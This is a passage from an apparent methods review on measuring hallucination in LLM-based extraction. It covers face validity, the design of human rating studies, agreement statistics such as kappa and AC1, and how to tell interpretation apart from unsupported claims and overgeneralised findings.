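Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, report a milder case, in which ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Dependence was stronger among the most accurate judges. Using a different type of checker may not be enough to avoid shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that decision models and ordinary LLM judges also tended to make the same mistakes, though it tested them on grading tasks rather than on checks against a source.

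It is still sensible to choose a judge from a different family than the extractor, since models from the same family share more errors. But no combination of models can reveal an error that they all make. Hossain and colleagues recommend keeping a small set of trusted examples to measure each judge's accuracy and find the mistakes that judges share. In SafePassage, an annotator could label about 250 values in an hour, which suggests that such a set can be quick to build, at least for a narrow task.

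## What do human ratings of face validity show?

Finding a model judge's mistakes requires trusted examples, and these have to come from people who read the source and the claim and decide whether the source supports the claim. But people sometimes accept a claim because they have checked it and sometimes because it looks reasonable, so a rating study needs a design that can distinguish the two.

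### Looking right and being supported

*Face validity* is a term from the measurement literature. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, defines it as an informal judgement, based on surface inspection, that a measure appears to assess what it should. For example, a spelling test made up of dictated words has face validity. Similarly, an extraction has face validity if, on inspection, it looks like a fair report of its source.

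*A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) compares face validity to a statistical test in which only a rejection is informative, because a measure that looks wrong is invalid, but one that looks right may be invalid too. Face validity is a subjective judgement, but *Face Validity Revisited* (1985) presents data suggesting that researchers can measure it reliably. Even if ratings are reliable, raters could all agree that an extraction looks right when the source does not support it.

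*A scoping review of measures to assess health professionals’ competencies* defines face validity alongside content, criterion and construct validity. Applied to a test for hallucination, the four come to this:

| Kind | General question | Question for a hallucination test |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Does the measure look right? | Do the rating question and the labels seem sensible? |
| Content | Does it cover everything it should? | Do the rated claims include dates, causes and motives as well as copied names? |
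| Criterion | Does it match a relevant outside result? | Do raters reject claims in which someone has planted an error? |
| Construct | Does it measure the intended thing? | Do the ratings follow the passage even when a claim is plausible or true? |

Construct validity is hard to establish because nobody can directly observe whether a passage supports a claim. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, give the example of teacher effectiveness, which many US school districts estimate from changes in students' test scores. This method looks sensible, but it assumes that the scores reflect everything that makes a teacher effective. A hallucination study likewise assumes that raters answer "yes" because the passage supports the claim, but they may answer "yes" only because they believe the claim.

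Claim 3 about the bus fleet, that the council wanted to cut emissions, has face validity but no support in the source text. It is about the right council and buses and gives a motive councils often have, so a rater who looks only for contradictions will pass it.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced errors of this kind by asking a model for plausible but incorrect answers about news articles. One article reported that leaving food for predators had cut predation on the nests of the capercaillie, a threatened bird, from 53% to 22%. The model's invented answer was that breeding success had risen by 35% and predator sightings had dropped by 70%, which a reader could recognise as wrong only by checking the article.

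The wording of the question therefore matters a lot. A sensible rater might answer three versions of it as follows.

| Claim | Is it plausible? | Is it true? | Does the passage support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The council replaced 40 buses in March 2019 | Yes | Yes, if the passage is accurate | Yes |
| 2. The council replaced 60 buses | Yes | No, if the passage is accurate | No |
| 3. The council wanted to cut emissions | Yes | Perhaps | No |
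| 4. The electric buses raised ridership | Yes | Perhaps | No |
| 5. Electric buses have no exhaust | Yes | Yes | No |

On these five claims, the plausibility question would give a hallucination rate of zero and the support question a rate of 80%. Asking the two questions separately is one way to stop raters from mixing them up. In *FEQA* (2020), crowd workers first judged whether a summary sentence was meaningful or nonsensical, without regard to the source. They then judged whether it was faithful to the source, but only if they had found it meaningful.

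Mixing up support and truth distorts results too. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) had people label 900 model answers to general-knowledge questions for factual correctness, then compared LLM judges with those labels. For most pairings of judge and answering model, the judge agreed better with the human labels when asked whether the answer was correct than when asked whether a short reference answer supported it. Judges asked about support tended to reject true details that weren't in the reference answer. In extraction, a rater asked about truth would make the opposite mistake and accept the exhaust claim.

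### Running a rating study

Raters should judge small claims rather than whole summaries. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods on 120 long summaries of stories and biomedical papers, with three raters per summary for each method. Some raters scored a summary as a whole. Others marked each clause yes or no, and the score was the percentage marked yes. On a 100-point scale, scores for the same summary had an average standard deviation of 14.0 when raters judged the whole and 7.8 when they judged clauses. Part of that reduction occurs because raters' mistakes cancel out when many small judgements are averaged, but the clause labels also show where the summary's errors are. Labelling a random half of the clauses ranked the summaries in much the same order, but increased the spread between raters by 30 to 40%.

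Each rater needs the claim, enough of the surrounding output to understand it, and the whole source. Almost all the raters Krishna and colleagues questioned said they had to read the entire document before judging. Raters should not see which model produced the claim or how an automatic checker labelled it. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, hid model predictions and earlier labels so that these would not anchor the annotator. Hiding the model's name matters most when a study compares two models, because a rater who expects the newer one to do better may judge its claims more leniently. Shuffling the two models' claims together also helps.

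Krishna and colleagues count a statement as an error if it contradicts the source, or if the source does not directly state, heavily imply or logically entail it. People could still disagree about whether the source "heavily implies" the council's motive. For extraction, a tighter question might be: "Does the passage support this claim? You may use common knowledge to understand the passage, but not to fill in what it leaves out."

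The raters then need a set of possible answers. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 64 human evaluations of hallucination. In 28 of them raters chose a category, such as yes or no, in 14 they used a graded scale, and in 12 they marked the hallucinated words. A yes or no suits a small claim and converts directly into a rate. A graded scale lets raters express doubt, but people use a label like "mostly supported" differently, and someone must later choose a cut-off. Marking words shows where the error is in a long sentence, but raters then have to agree on where it starts and ends as well as whether it exists.

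A "cannot tell" option helps if it is reserved for claims that make no sense by themselves. Someone who has read the whole bus passage and found no motive should answer "not supported", because the question is whether the passage supports the claim. Zhang and colleagues had a label for unclear sentences and fragments. Their annotator applied it to between 2 and 11% of sentences in three sets of summaries, but to 54% in a fourth, where a program had often split the text badly. Frequent "cannot tell" answers are a reason to repair the claims before rating any more.

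Careful raters will still differ on some claims, and Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, label two sorts of disagreement separately. A sentence is "out-dependent" if it follows from the document only with the help of outside knowledge. For example, a document says that the golfer Jack Nicklaus became the youngest person to wear a green jacket in 1963, and the summary says he won the Masters Tournament. Only readers who know golf can connect the two. A sentence is "ambiguous" if the document supports one reading of it but not another. One summary says that a plant "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The document dates the protests to 2007 but not the move, so it supports the sentence only if "in 2007" refers to the protests alone.

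These labels can change the measured hallucination rate a lot. Raters marked 6% of GPT-5's summary sentences as unfaithful and another 16% as out-dependent or ambiguous. If they could answer only "yes" or "no", they would have to mark each sentence in that 16% as either faithful or unfaithful, and the rate could be anywhere from 6% to 22%.

Some studies ask raters to copy out the evidence for each verdict. This makes raters check supported claims carefully, but it is often impossible for unsupported ones. In *FABLES* (2024), a study of book summaries, raters cited evidence for every part of their reasoning only 51.6% of the time. Whenever they cited none, they had found nothing in the book that supported or refuted the claim.

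Whether the raters should be experts depends on the source. Any careful adult can judge the bus passage, but judging a pathology report requires knowing which terms are equivalent. Both lay and expert raters need instructions and practice. *Position* (2025), a paper on measuring the behaviour of AI systems, recommends guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and then a pilot to find ambiguities. The emissions claim would make a good counterexample. Ding and colleagues' two raters, both graduate students who had published on trustworthy AI, studied example cases and passed a quiz on difficult ones. While rating, they also answered intermediate questions, such as whether the document supported the sentence, and the software rejected any final label inconsistent with those answers.

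At least two people should label each claim, or a random sample of the claims, without seeing each other's answers. In Valjakka and colleagues' study, one annotator labelled all 900 answers and another independently labelled 300 of them. When raters differ, a third person or a discussion can decide the final label, but researchers should keep the original answers because they can calculate agreement only from those. Asking a second person to review the first person's labels is quicker and catches careless mistakes, but the reviewer may just accept the existing labels.

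### Agreement when hallucinations are rare

Suppose two raters judge 100 extracted claims, most of them sound.

| | Rater B accepts | Rater B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater A accepts** | 92 | 3 |
| **Rater A rejects** | 3 | 2 |

They gave the same answer on 94 claims, so raw agreement is 0.94. Cohen's kappa, the statistic used earlier to compare two automatic checkers, corrects this for chance. Each rater accepted 95 claims and rejected 5, and two people who did that at random would agree at a rate of 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. Kappa is then

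κ = (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.37

Gwet's AC1 has the same form but estimates chance agreement differently. If p is the average share of claims that the raters accept, chance agreement is 2p(1 − p), which here is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095. So

AC1 = (0.94 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) ≈ 0.93

These raters barely agree by kappa but agree almost perfectly by AC1, because hallucinations are rare. Kappa estimates chance agreement by assuming that each rater accepted the same number of claims as before but picked them at random. Two people who accept nearly every claim will nearly always agree even then, so the raters could exceed chance by at most 9.5 percentage points, and they exceeded it by 3.5. AC1 assumes that raters guess only on hard claims, and it treats a lopsided split between accepted and rejected claims as a sign that few were hard, so it makes only a small correction for chance. If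 the raters had both accepted 47 claims and both rejected 47, with the same six disagreements, kappa and AC1 would both be 0.88.

Rejections matter most in a hallucination study. Each rater rejected five claims, but only two were the same, so when one rater rejected a claim, the other also rejected it only 40% of the time. Kappa reflects this weak agreement on rejections, while AC1 mostly reflects the 92 easy claims that both raters accepted. AC1 can be high even when one rater does no work. If Rater A accepts all 100 claims without reading the passage and Rater B rejects five, raw agreement is 0.95, AC1 is about 0.95 and kappa is zero.

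A high AC1 may not mean that annotators agree about doubtful items. For *PerHalluEval*, Hosseini, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) had three people check each of 8,000 Persian answers and summaries into which language models had deliberately written hallucinations. They chose AC1 because it is robust to prevalence, and reported 0.89 for the answers and 0.91 for the summaries. A majority of the three confirmed the hallucination in 96% of the answers and 98% of the summaries. So few items were in doubt that AC1 would be high even if the annotators often disagreed about them.

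Kappa depends on how common hallucinations are, which varies widely between studies. Valjakka and colleagues' two annotators reached a kappa of 0.808 on a set where about 45% of the answers were hallucinated, so that figure can't be compared with 0.37 from a set where 5% were. Publishing the four counts in the table avoids this problem because readers can calculate any agreement statistic from them. Readers can also see how much the hallucination rate depends on the rule for settling disagreements. Here the rate is 2% if both raters must reject a claim and 8% if one rejection is enough.

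### What published studies leave out

Few studies give enough detail for such calculations. The 64 evaluations that Schmidtová and colleagues surveyed came from 61 papers published between 2019 and 2024, chosen from those that mentioned hallucination and human evaluation most often. The papers gave no agreement figure for 27 of the evaluations. Schmidtová and colleagues classed agreement as high in 20 of the rest, medium in 15 and low in only two. They suspect that low figures go unpublished because peer reviewers may hold them against a paper. They argue that reviewers shouldn't do this, at least when the study was careful, because low agreement can mean that the claims are debatable rather than that the raters were careless.

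Only 22 of the evaluations had a description of quality assurance, most often a pilot. Guidelines of some kind were available for 46, but only six gave raters examples. Some teams may have shown raters examples without mentioning it, so these counts are a better measure of what was reported than of what was done. Still, without examples a reader can't tell whether the raters would have accepted a claim like the one about emissions. Eleven papers didn't make clear what raters were supposed to check the output against. One set of instructions reserved the best score for "no stuff that is not factual", which seems to be about truth and doesn't mention the source.

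### One label for a whole output

Many datasets of rated summaries have a single human label per summary. By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. Zhang and colleagues suspected that raters instead accept a summary when most of it is supported, which they call *averaging bias*.

To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues needed a label for every sentence, which the four benchmarks they studied did not have. They used five open-weight language models, with between 4 and 32 billion parameters, to mark each sentence 1 (supported) or 0 (unsupported), then combined the marks by taking either the minimum or the mean. For a three-sentence summary with one unsupported sentence, the minimum is 0 and the mean is 0.67. If people applied the strict rule and the models made no mistakes, the minimum would always match the human label. The researchers therefore measured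 whether the minimum or the mean correlated better with the human labels.

They also looked at "suspicious" summaries, which people had labelled faithful although all five models flagged at least one sentence as unsupported. An annotator went through up to 25 of these per benchmark and checked the sentences that all five had flagged.

| Benchmark | Models for which the mean fitted better | Suspicious share of summaries labelled faithful | Flagged sentences confirmed as unsupported |
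|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 3 of 5 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 5 of 5 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 3 of 5 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 5 of 5 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

The annotator confirmed that 61 of the 78 flagged sentences were unsupported, found 6 supported and could not decide on 11. Some text that humans labeled "faithful" clearly contains errors.

The evidence that raters *average* is weaker, because it depends on the models. A single false alarm from a model drops the minimum to 0 but barely moves the mean, so an inaccurate model would make the mean fit better even if people followed the strict rule. Zhang and colleagues calculated how accurate a model must be to rule this out, and all five models met that threshold when compared with human labels for sentences from 100 summaries. However, the calculation assumes that a model's errors on different sentences are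 independent, and real errors often cluster.

The two benchmarks with the clearest results, AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, are also the most doubtful. In AggreFact-Other, more than half the sampled sentences were unclear or fragments. Ding and colleagues list ChatGPT, not people, as the source of HaluEval's labels. If that is correct, HaluEval's results can't show how human raters behave.

The audit is limited because the annotators were the researchers themselves and could guess the models' verdicts. The screen hid the verdicts, but the annotators labeled only sentences that all five models had flagged. The audit also doesn't show whether a rater noticed a bad sentence and forgave it or never noticed it.

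In either case, raters for extraction should label each claim, and a program should then apply the strict rule to label the whole record. Even a single sentence may be too large a unit to label. Zhang and colleagues repeated their comparison on two datasets in which people had labelled sentences and models judged the smaller claims inside them. The mean fitted the human labels better for every model on both datasets.

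### Does showing the evidence help the rater?

Some extraction tools display a supporting passage next to each value. The passage could help a rater find the right place in the source, or it could make a bad claim look well founded.

Irons and colleagues tested three kinds of support on 162 members of the public. Each person checked 15 values that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals, and on average 30% of the values were wrong. One group had the full article as a PDF. Another had only the three paragraphs that best matched the wording of the value. The third had an explanation from a language model that was prompted to justify the value whether or not it was right.

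| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Values accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong values accepted (calculated) | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Correct values rejected (calculated) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

Confidence and overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but the kinds of mistakes people made differed a lot. Since 30% of the values were wrong, the share of wrong values that people accepted is (average acceptance − average accuracy + 0.3) / 0.6. People who read the AI explanation accepted about 60% of the wrong values, and felt as confident as everyone else. People who read the three paragraphs saved time and accepted the fewest wrong values, but they also rejected more correct ones, perhaps because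 the evidence they needed was elsewhere in the article. When a value was a list or a summary, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than those with the explanation.

Krishna and colleagues tested highlighted source sentences, which are closer to supporting quotations. They planted errors in 50 clauses from story summaries, left another 50 alone, and asked raters to judge them with the whole story available. Some raters saw no highlights, some saw sentences highlighted by a program, and some saw the best supporting sentences, chosen by hand. Accuracy was 93% without highlights and 92% with either kind. Hand-picked highlights cut the time per clause from 115.6 to 60.4 seconds over the first five clauses, but the advantage disappeared as raters got to know the story. Highlights might help more on harder material, since raters were already 93% accurate without them.

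People also trust answers more when they come with evidence, even if the evidence is poor. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. People trusted the answers more when there were citations, even random ones. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less, but they may have checked because they already had doubts.

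None of these experiments found that showing people evidence made them more accurate overall. A quotation is still worth showing to raters because it helps them work faster, but only if it is marked in the full source so they can read the sentences around it. Raters should not see a model's argument for the claim until they have answered.

### People as the reference standard

Researchers still usually measure automatic checkers against human ratings. The best reason is that the definition of support rests on readers' judgement, so a careful reader's verdict is very close to the thing being measured, whereas a model's verdict is a prediction of it. Schmidtová and colleagues add that people bring specialist knowledge, notice kinds of error that nobody had listed in advance, and supply the labels that developers need to build automatic checkers.

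In Valjakka and colleagues' data, the two human annotators also agreed with each other (kappa of 0.808) substantially more than any automatic method agreed overall with a human annotator. Following the same detailed protocol probably helped the two annotators agree. Their labels concerned whether claims were true, rather than whether the source text supported them.

The argument from definition applies only to careful readers, though, and raters are not always careful. Ding, Luo and colleagues trained their raters and had a second person review each label. They still ran five language models over the labels they had not marked as out-dependent or ambiguous, and rechecked every case where any model disagreed. They also thank a reader for correcting dozens of mistakes in the dataset.

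Models are therefore useful for finding doubtful labels, as long as people give their own answers first and make the final decision. But rechecking only the disputed claims misses any mistake that both the raters and the models made, so people should also recheck a random sample of the undisputed claims.

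## When does an extraction go beyond the text into interpretation?

Many of the claims that careful raters disagree about are interpretations, which need a judgement or an assumption beyond what the source states. The claims that the council wanted to cut emissions and that the electric buses raised ridership are both interpretations, and the passage supports neither. The claim that the council's new buses have no exhaust also rests on an assumption, but most readers would accept it. A test therefore can't reject every claim that the source doesn't state.

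### Six kinds of interpretation

People infer motives so readily that they may not notice. *Entailed Between the Lines* (Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "After reading the ARR reviews, Kim had to go stuff himself with cheesecake." (ARR reviews assess submitted research papers.) Readers conclude that Kim found the reviews unpleasant. The wording justifies this conclusion because "had to" and "stuff himself" present the cheesecake as a reaction, but the bus passage has no such cue.

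The ridership claim turns a correlation into a cause, and models make the same mistake when summarizing real research. One study of women who had had diabetes in pregnancy found that each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. In ChatGPT-4o's summary, each healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) gives this as an example of a change of tense, though the change from association to cause seems more serious.

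A false causal link is easy to miss when the facts on either side of it are correct. Zhou, You and colleagues (2026), in *LOOMSUM*, found such links in summaries of financial reports. One summary attributed a $10.8 million recovery in credit-loss provisions to "better-than-expected loan performance", which doesn't appear in the evidence they quote. They score such a claim from 0 to 1 on its number, its explanation and the link between them, and keep the lowest score. If the number and the explanation each score 1 and the link scores 0.25, the claim gets 0.25, whereas an average would give it 0.75.

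Dropping the conditions on a finding widens its scope. Peters and Chin-Yee quote a trial which found that weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary omits the doses, the 26 weeks and the placebo, and adds a claim about safety, which the quoted conclusion doesn't mention.

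An extraction goes beyond the text when it drops the source's hedging, for example by changing "may" to "does". One of the checklists in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes questions about whether a summary omits words such as "suggests" or "appears to", and whether it presents a hypothesis as an established fact. Only lost hedges should count as errors, not added ones, because a source that states something outright also supports a more cautious version of it. Sometimes the source itself lacks a hedge it needs, and an extractor that repeats the overconfident claim is still faithful to the source. In *SciZoom* (2026), a study of machine-learning papers, hedging words were 22.8% rarer in abstracts written after the arrival of language models.

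An implicature is something a speaker conveys without stating it. In one of Havaldar and colleagues' examples, Diane asks Sophie whether she would like to go to a party, and Sophie answers, "I am too tired." Sophie has declined, so an extractor should enter "no" in the field "Will Sophie attend?" This inference is safe only if the extractor has also read what follows, because Sophie could have added "but I'll come anyway".

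Finally, an extractor may have to assign a text to a theoretical category that the text never mentions. Social scientists have long done this in content analysis, where people called coders sort texts into categories. They distinguish *manifest* content, which is on the surface of the text, from *latent* content, which a coder has to infer. For example, the statement that the council replaced 40 buses is manifest content, while a coder has to infer whether the passage presents the purchase as a success. Latent coding need not be arbitrary, since a codebook with definitions and worked examples can bring coders into close agreement. But their agreement shows only that they apply the codebook in the same way, and the codebook may still fit the text badly.

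### How much disagreement is interpretation?

In *Hallucination vs interpretation*, Long, Boscardin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how often differences between a model's answers and people's are a matter of interpretation. Human reviewers had already answered 17 questions about each of 187 papers for a published review of AI in medical education, and the researchers had GPT-4o answer the same questions. For each question, the model had to find relevant quotations, explain how they led to an answer, and then give the answer. This produced 3,179 pairs of human and model answers.

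Some questions were about information stated explicitly in the text, such as the title or the country. Others required a classification under a theoretical scheme, such as SAMR or Kirkpatrick's. SAMR sorts uses of technology by how much they change a task, from directly replacing the old method to creating a task that was impossible before. Kirkpatrick's scheme sorts the outcomes of training, from whether participants liked it to whether it improved an organisation's results.

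AI and humans agreed often on titles, countries, aims and results, but much less on SAMR, Kirkpatrick levels, study design and the reason for using AI. Two of the researchers then answered five of the questions again for 30 papers. They too agreed less with the original reviewers on the same questions, and they reproduced the reviewers' answers no better than GPT-4o-mini did.

The researchers also compared the differing answers with the papers themselves.

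| Result | Pairs of answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI and human answers agreed | 2,410 | 75.8% |
| They differed, but both were complete and justifiable | 330 | 10.4% |
| They differed, and at least one lacked detail or was slightly misclassified | 253 | 8.0% |
| They differed, and at least one was inaccurate | 186 | 5.9% |

The AI's answer was inaccurate in 48 cases (1.51% of the total) and the human's in 139 (4.37%), including one case where both were inaccurate. Long and colleagues, who have applied for a patent on their workflow, conclude that most of the variation comes from interpretation and very little from hallucination.

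All 48 errors behind the 1.51% were omissions or misclassifications, and Long and colleagues found no case in which the AI invented a statement and attributed it to a paper. The 1.51% isn't a strict hallucination rate because it includes omissions. A misclassification can be a hallucination, though. For example, the AI recorded a survey about the use of AI as a study that had itself used AI to generate content. A strict count would include errors like this and leave out omissions, but it can't be calculated from the published figures because 36 of the 48 errors are in groups that mix omissions and misclassifications.

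No one checked the 2,410 pairs in which the AI and the human agreed, either. If both had made the same mistake in 1% of them, the study's count of AI errors would rise by 24, or about half.

The comparison with humans is also shaky. Judgements about which answers were wrong relied partly on GPT-5-mini, a language model from the same company as GPT-4o. Kim and colleagues' results on shared errors suggest that this connection could favour the AI's answers. But Long and colleagues excluded GPT-5 from the analysis because its training data probably included the published answers. If GPT-5-mini's training data included them too, that could favour the humans. The researchers had also refined the AI's instructions until its agreement with these same human answers stopped improving. Some of the human "errors" may be reasonable answers to a slightly different question.

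The claim that people and AI struggle with the same questions is based on a correlation of 0.99 across the five repeated questions. That correlation isn't decisive, because three of the questions had high agreement and two had low agreement, and any measure that separates the two groups will produce a high correlation.

The breakdown by question is more informative.

| Question | Pairs that differed | Both justifiable | AI inaccurate | Human inaccurate |
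|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results | 83 | 73 | 0 | 1 |
| Implications | 75 | 63 | 0 | 7 |
| Study design | 76 | 42 | 1 | 5 |
| Kirkpatrick level | 35 | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| SAMR level | 97 | 1 | 16 | 13 |

Most of the differences in which both answers were justifiable came from questions that asked for a summary. Two careful readers can pick different findings from the same paper without either inferring anything. The two theoretical schemes call for the most interpretation, yet both answers were justifiable in only 4 of 132 cases. These schemes also produced half of the AI's 48 errors. Either the schemes have right answers that people and models often miss, or the adjudicators assumed that each paper had one best level. Long and colleagues acknowledge that answers one level off, which they counted as minor errors, may also be matters of interpretation.

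They also argue that hallucinations would be spread fairly evenly across questions, whereas the disagreements were concentrated on a few. This is the weakest part of their case, because a model is probably more likely to invent an answer when the paper doesn't give one, and people are also more likely to disagree there. The disagreements would therefore be concentrated under either explanation. The check of individual answers against the papers is better evidence against invention.

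*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) suggests that a difference from a human answer is a poor sign of hallucination. GPT-5 added information missing from the experts' answers in 62 of 75 question instances about cancer research, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 51. The source papers supported all of these additions. The smaller GPT-5 Nano added information in 69 instances, 7 of which contained a hallucination or distortion. Seventy-five instances are too few to rule out a hallucination rate of a few per cent for the larger models, but counting every addition as an error would have greatly overstated the number of errors.

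### When support depends on outside knowledge

The golf and factory examples in the previous section come from VeriGray, a dataset whose labels Ding and colleagues define formally. In their definitions, D is the document, E is knowledge of the outside world, and s is a sentence from a summary; ⊨ means "entails" and ⊭ means "does not entail".

- **Supported**: D ⊨ s. The label is "explicit" if the document has an equivalent for everything in the sentence and "implicit" otherwise.
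- **Contradicting**: D ⊨ not-s.
- **Out-Dependent**: D ⊭ s, but D and E together ⊨ s.
- **Fabricated**: the document neither entails nor contradicts s, and adding E doesn't help.
- **Ambiguous**: different readings of the sentence or the document lead to different labels.

Knowledge of the language, including how people use it in conversation, counts as part of D. Sophie's refusal would therefore be supported.

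The dataset has 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries. The annotators found 61% explicitly supported, 13% implicitly supported and about 15% contradicted or fabricated. Another 9% were Out-Dependent and under 1% Ambiguous, so nearly all the borderline sentences involved outside knowledge rather than unclear wording. The share of contradicted or fabricated sentences ranged from 3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 32% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

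Annotators easily miss their own use of outside knowledge. Ding and colleagues took their documents from FaithBench, an earlier dataset with a "Benign" label for hallucinations that readers find acceptable because they are true or sensible. One article reports the shortlist in the 46th year of the Booker Prize, and the summary calls it the 2014 shortlist. All the FaithBench annotators marked the sentence as consistent with the article, but working out the year requires knowing when the prize began. In an Ambiguous case, Turkey says that a Russian jet ignored warnings to leave "its airspace", which the summary changes to "Syrian airspace". Whether the article supports or contradicts the summary depends on what "its" refers to.

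The Out-Dependent label has a drawback for extraction because it doesn't distinguish claims that draw on the source text from claims that follow from outside knowledge alone. It fits both "The council's new buses have no exhaust" and "Electric buses have no exhaust", since the text and outside knowledge together entail anything that outside knowledge entails by itself. Asking whether outside knowledge is enough without the text would separate the two.

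The label can also change with what an annotator finds online. VeriGray's annotators searched the web and had to cite a page for each Out-Dependent sentence. If an annotator found council minutes that gave emissions as the reason for buying the buses, the label on the motive claim would change from Fabricated to Out-Dependent, even though the passage still wouldn't support it. A test of extraction should count the claim as unsupported under either label.

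LLM judges mostly labelled Out-Dependent sentences as supported, even with the definitions in their prompt, perhaps because they used their own knowledge to fill in what the document lacked. They were better at identifying the easy cases. When GPT-5 had relevant web pages to consult, it labelled over 60% of sentences "explicitly supported", and fewer than 4% of those were hallucinations. A reviewer could accept the sentences with that label and spend the time on the rest.

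### Should a reader's inferences count as support?

Strict annotators treat any unstated inference as a hallucination, and their best argument is consistency. Ding and colleagues point out that a widely used annotation scheme is based on what a "generic hearer" would accept, while real annotators differ in culture and expertise. Careful raters can therefore disagree about the green jacket, but under a strict rule they would give it the same label. Users can still draw the inference themselves later, and they will know it didn't come from the document.

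But a rule that strict would reject information that people want extracted. It would leave the party field blank after "I am too tired" and reject the date that a reader works out from "Thursday" in the air-fare story. Havaldar and colleagues argue that much of human communication depends on such implications, so a checker should accept them as entailed and label them "implied" to distinguish them from explicit statements.

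Researchers found that ordinary NLI models can't reliably recognise claims that a text implies but doesn't state. They trained the same model on each of four standard datasets and tested it on entailed claims from their own dataset. It recognised 90 to 98% of the explicit claims whichever dataset it was trained on, but only 50 to 53% of the implied claims with three of the datasets and 71% with the fourth. A pipeline that uses an off-the-shelf NLI checker may therefore apply a fairly strict and somewhat inconsistent rule, rejecting many implied claims, even though nobody chose that rule.

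Their dataset also shows why strict annotators worry. In one example, Jeanette tries many times to settle a noise problem with her neighbour and then "reluctantly" files a complaint. The dataset treats this as implying that she thinks bad neighbours should be held accountable, but she might just want to sleep. The inference is very similar to the one about the council's emissions, yet it seems unsuitable for a database of facts.

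Some of this disagreement will probably remain whatever instructions annotators receive. Researchers use the term *human label variation* for cases where annotators give different but plausible labels to the same item. *EVADE* (2025) describes a method, used for the VariErr NLI dataset, of separating such cases from mistakes. Annotators explain their labels, and a second round of judging decides whether each explanation supports its label. If two different labels for an item are both supported, they count as variation, while a label whose explanation doesn't support it is probably an error.

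Interpretation is also harder to score automatically. Zhou and colleagues compared an LLM judge's scores with human ratings of the same claims. The two correlated at 0.63 on whether a figure was linked to the right explanation, but only at 0.31 on whether an interpretation had enough support.

It seems better for an extractor to label implied claims as implied than to exclude them all or include them unmarked. Strict users can then filter them out, and more relaxed users can keep them.

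### Overgeneralised scientific findings

Reports of scientific findings are useful for studying widened scope because researchers usually state the limits of their findings. Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three changes: from a statement about a specific group to one about a whole category, from past to present tense, and from a description to a recommendation. They counted a summary as overgeneralised if it contained at least one of these broader forms and the original contained none.

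The table shows how many summaries of 100 medical abstracts did so, first with a plain request and then with an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 61 |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 8 |

Twenty of the abstracts already contained a broad conclusion, and Llama broadened the conclusions of 71 of the other 80. Asking for accuracy made three of these four models worse, for unknown reasons. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared other summaries, from GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, with experts' summaries of the same medical articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

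The coding depends on grammatical form, so these figures aren't hallucination rates either. One abstract reports that bariatric surgery "was associated with" fewer obesity-related cancers, and DeepSeek wrote that the study concluded it "is associated with" them. Few readers would call that unsupported. In another case, a procedure that "was safe and could be performed successfully" became "a safe and effective treatment option", a much larger step. Each counts as one overgeneralisation. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

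Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, tested newer systems on reports that draw on many documents. For each report's main conclusions, one model searched the cited documents for support and another searched for limits and counter-evidence. A judge then scored each conclusion from 1 (no stronger than the evidence) to 5, with 3 or more counted as materially overstated and 4 or more as severely overstated. The results below are for questions about AI research.

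| System | Conclusions overstated | Severely overstated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Sol 5.6 | 27% | 2% |
| GPT Luna 5.6 | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% | 4% |
| QUEST | 55% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 6% |
| DR Tulu | 61% | 7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 35% |

In one report, the evidence showed that three techniques could each reduce computing costs in particular settings. The system wrote that using all three together "ensures" that costs stay under control, though no cited document reported a test of the combination. As in the credit-loss example, the sources supported the separate facts but not the link the system drew between them.

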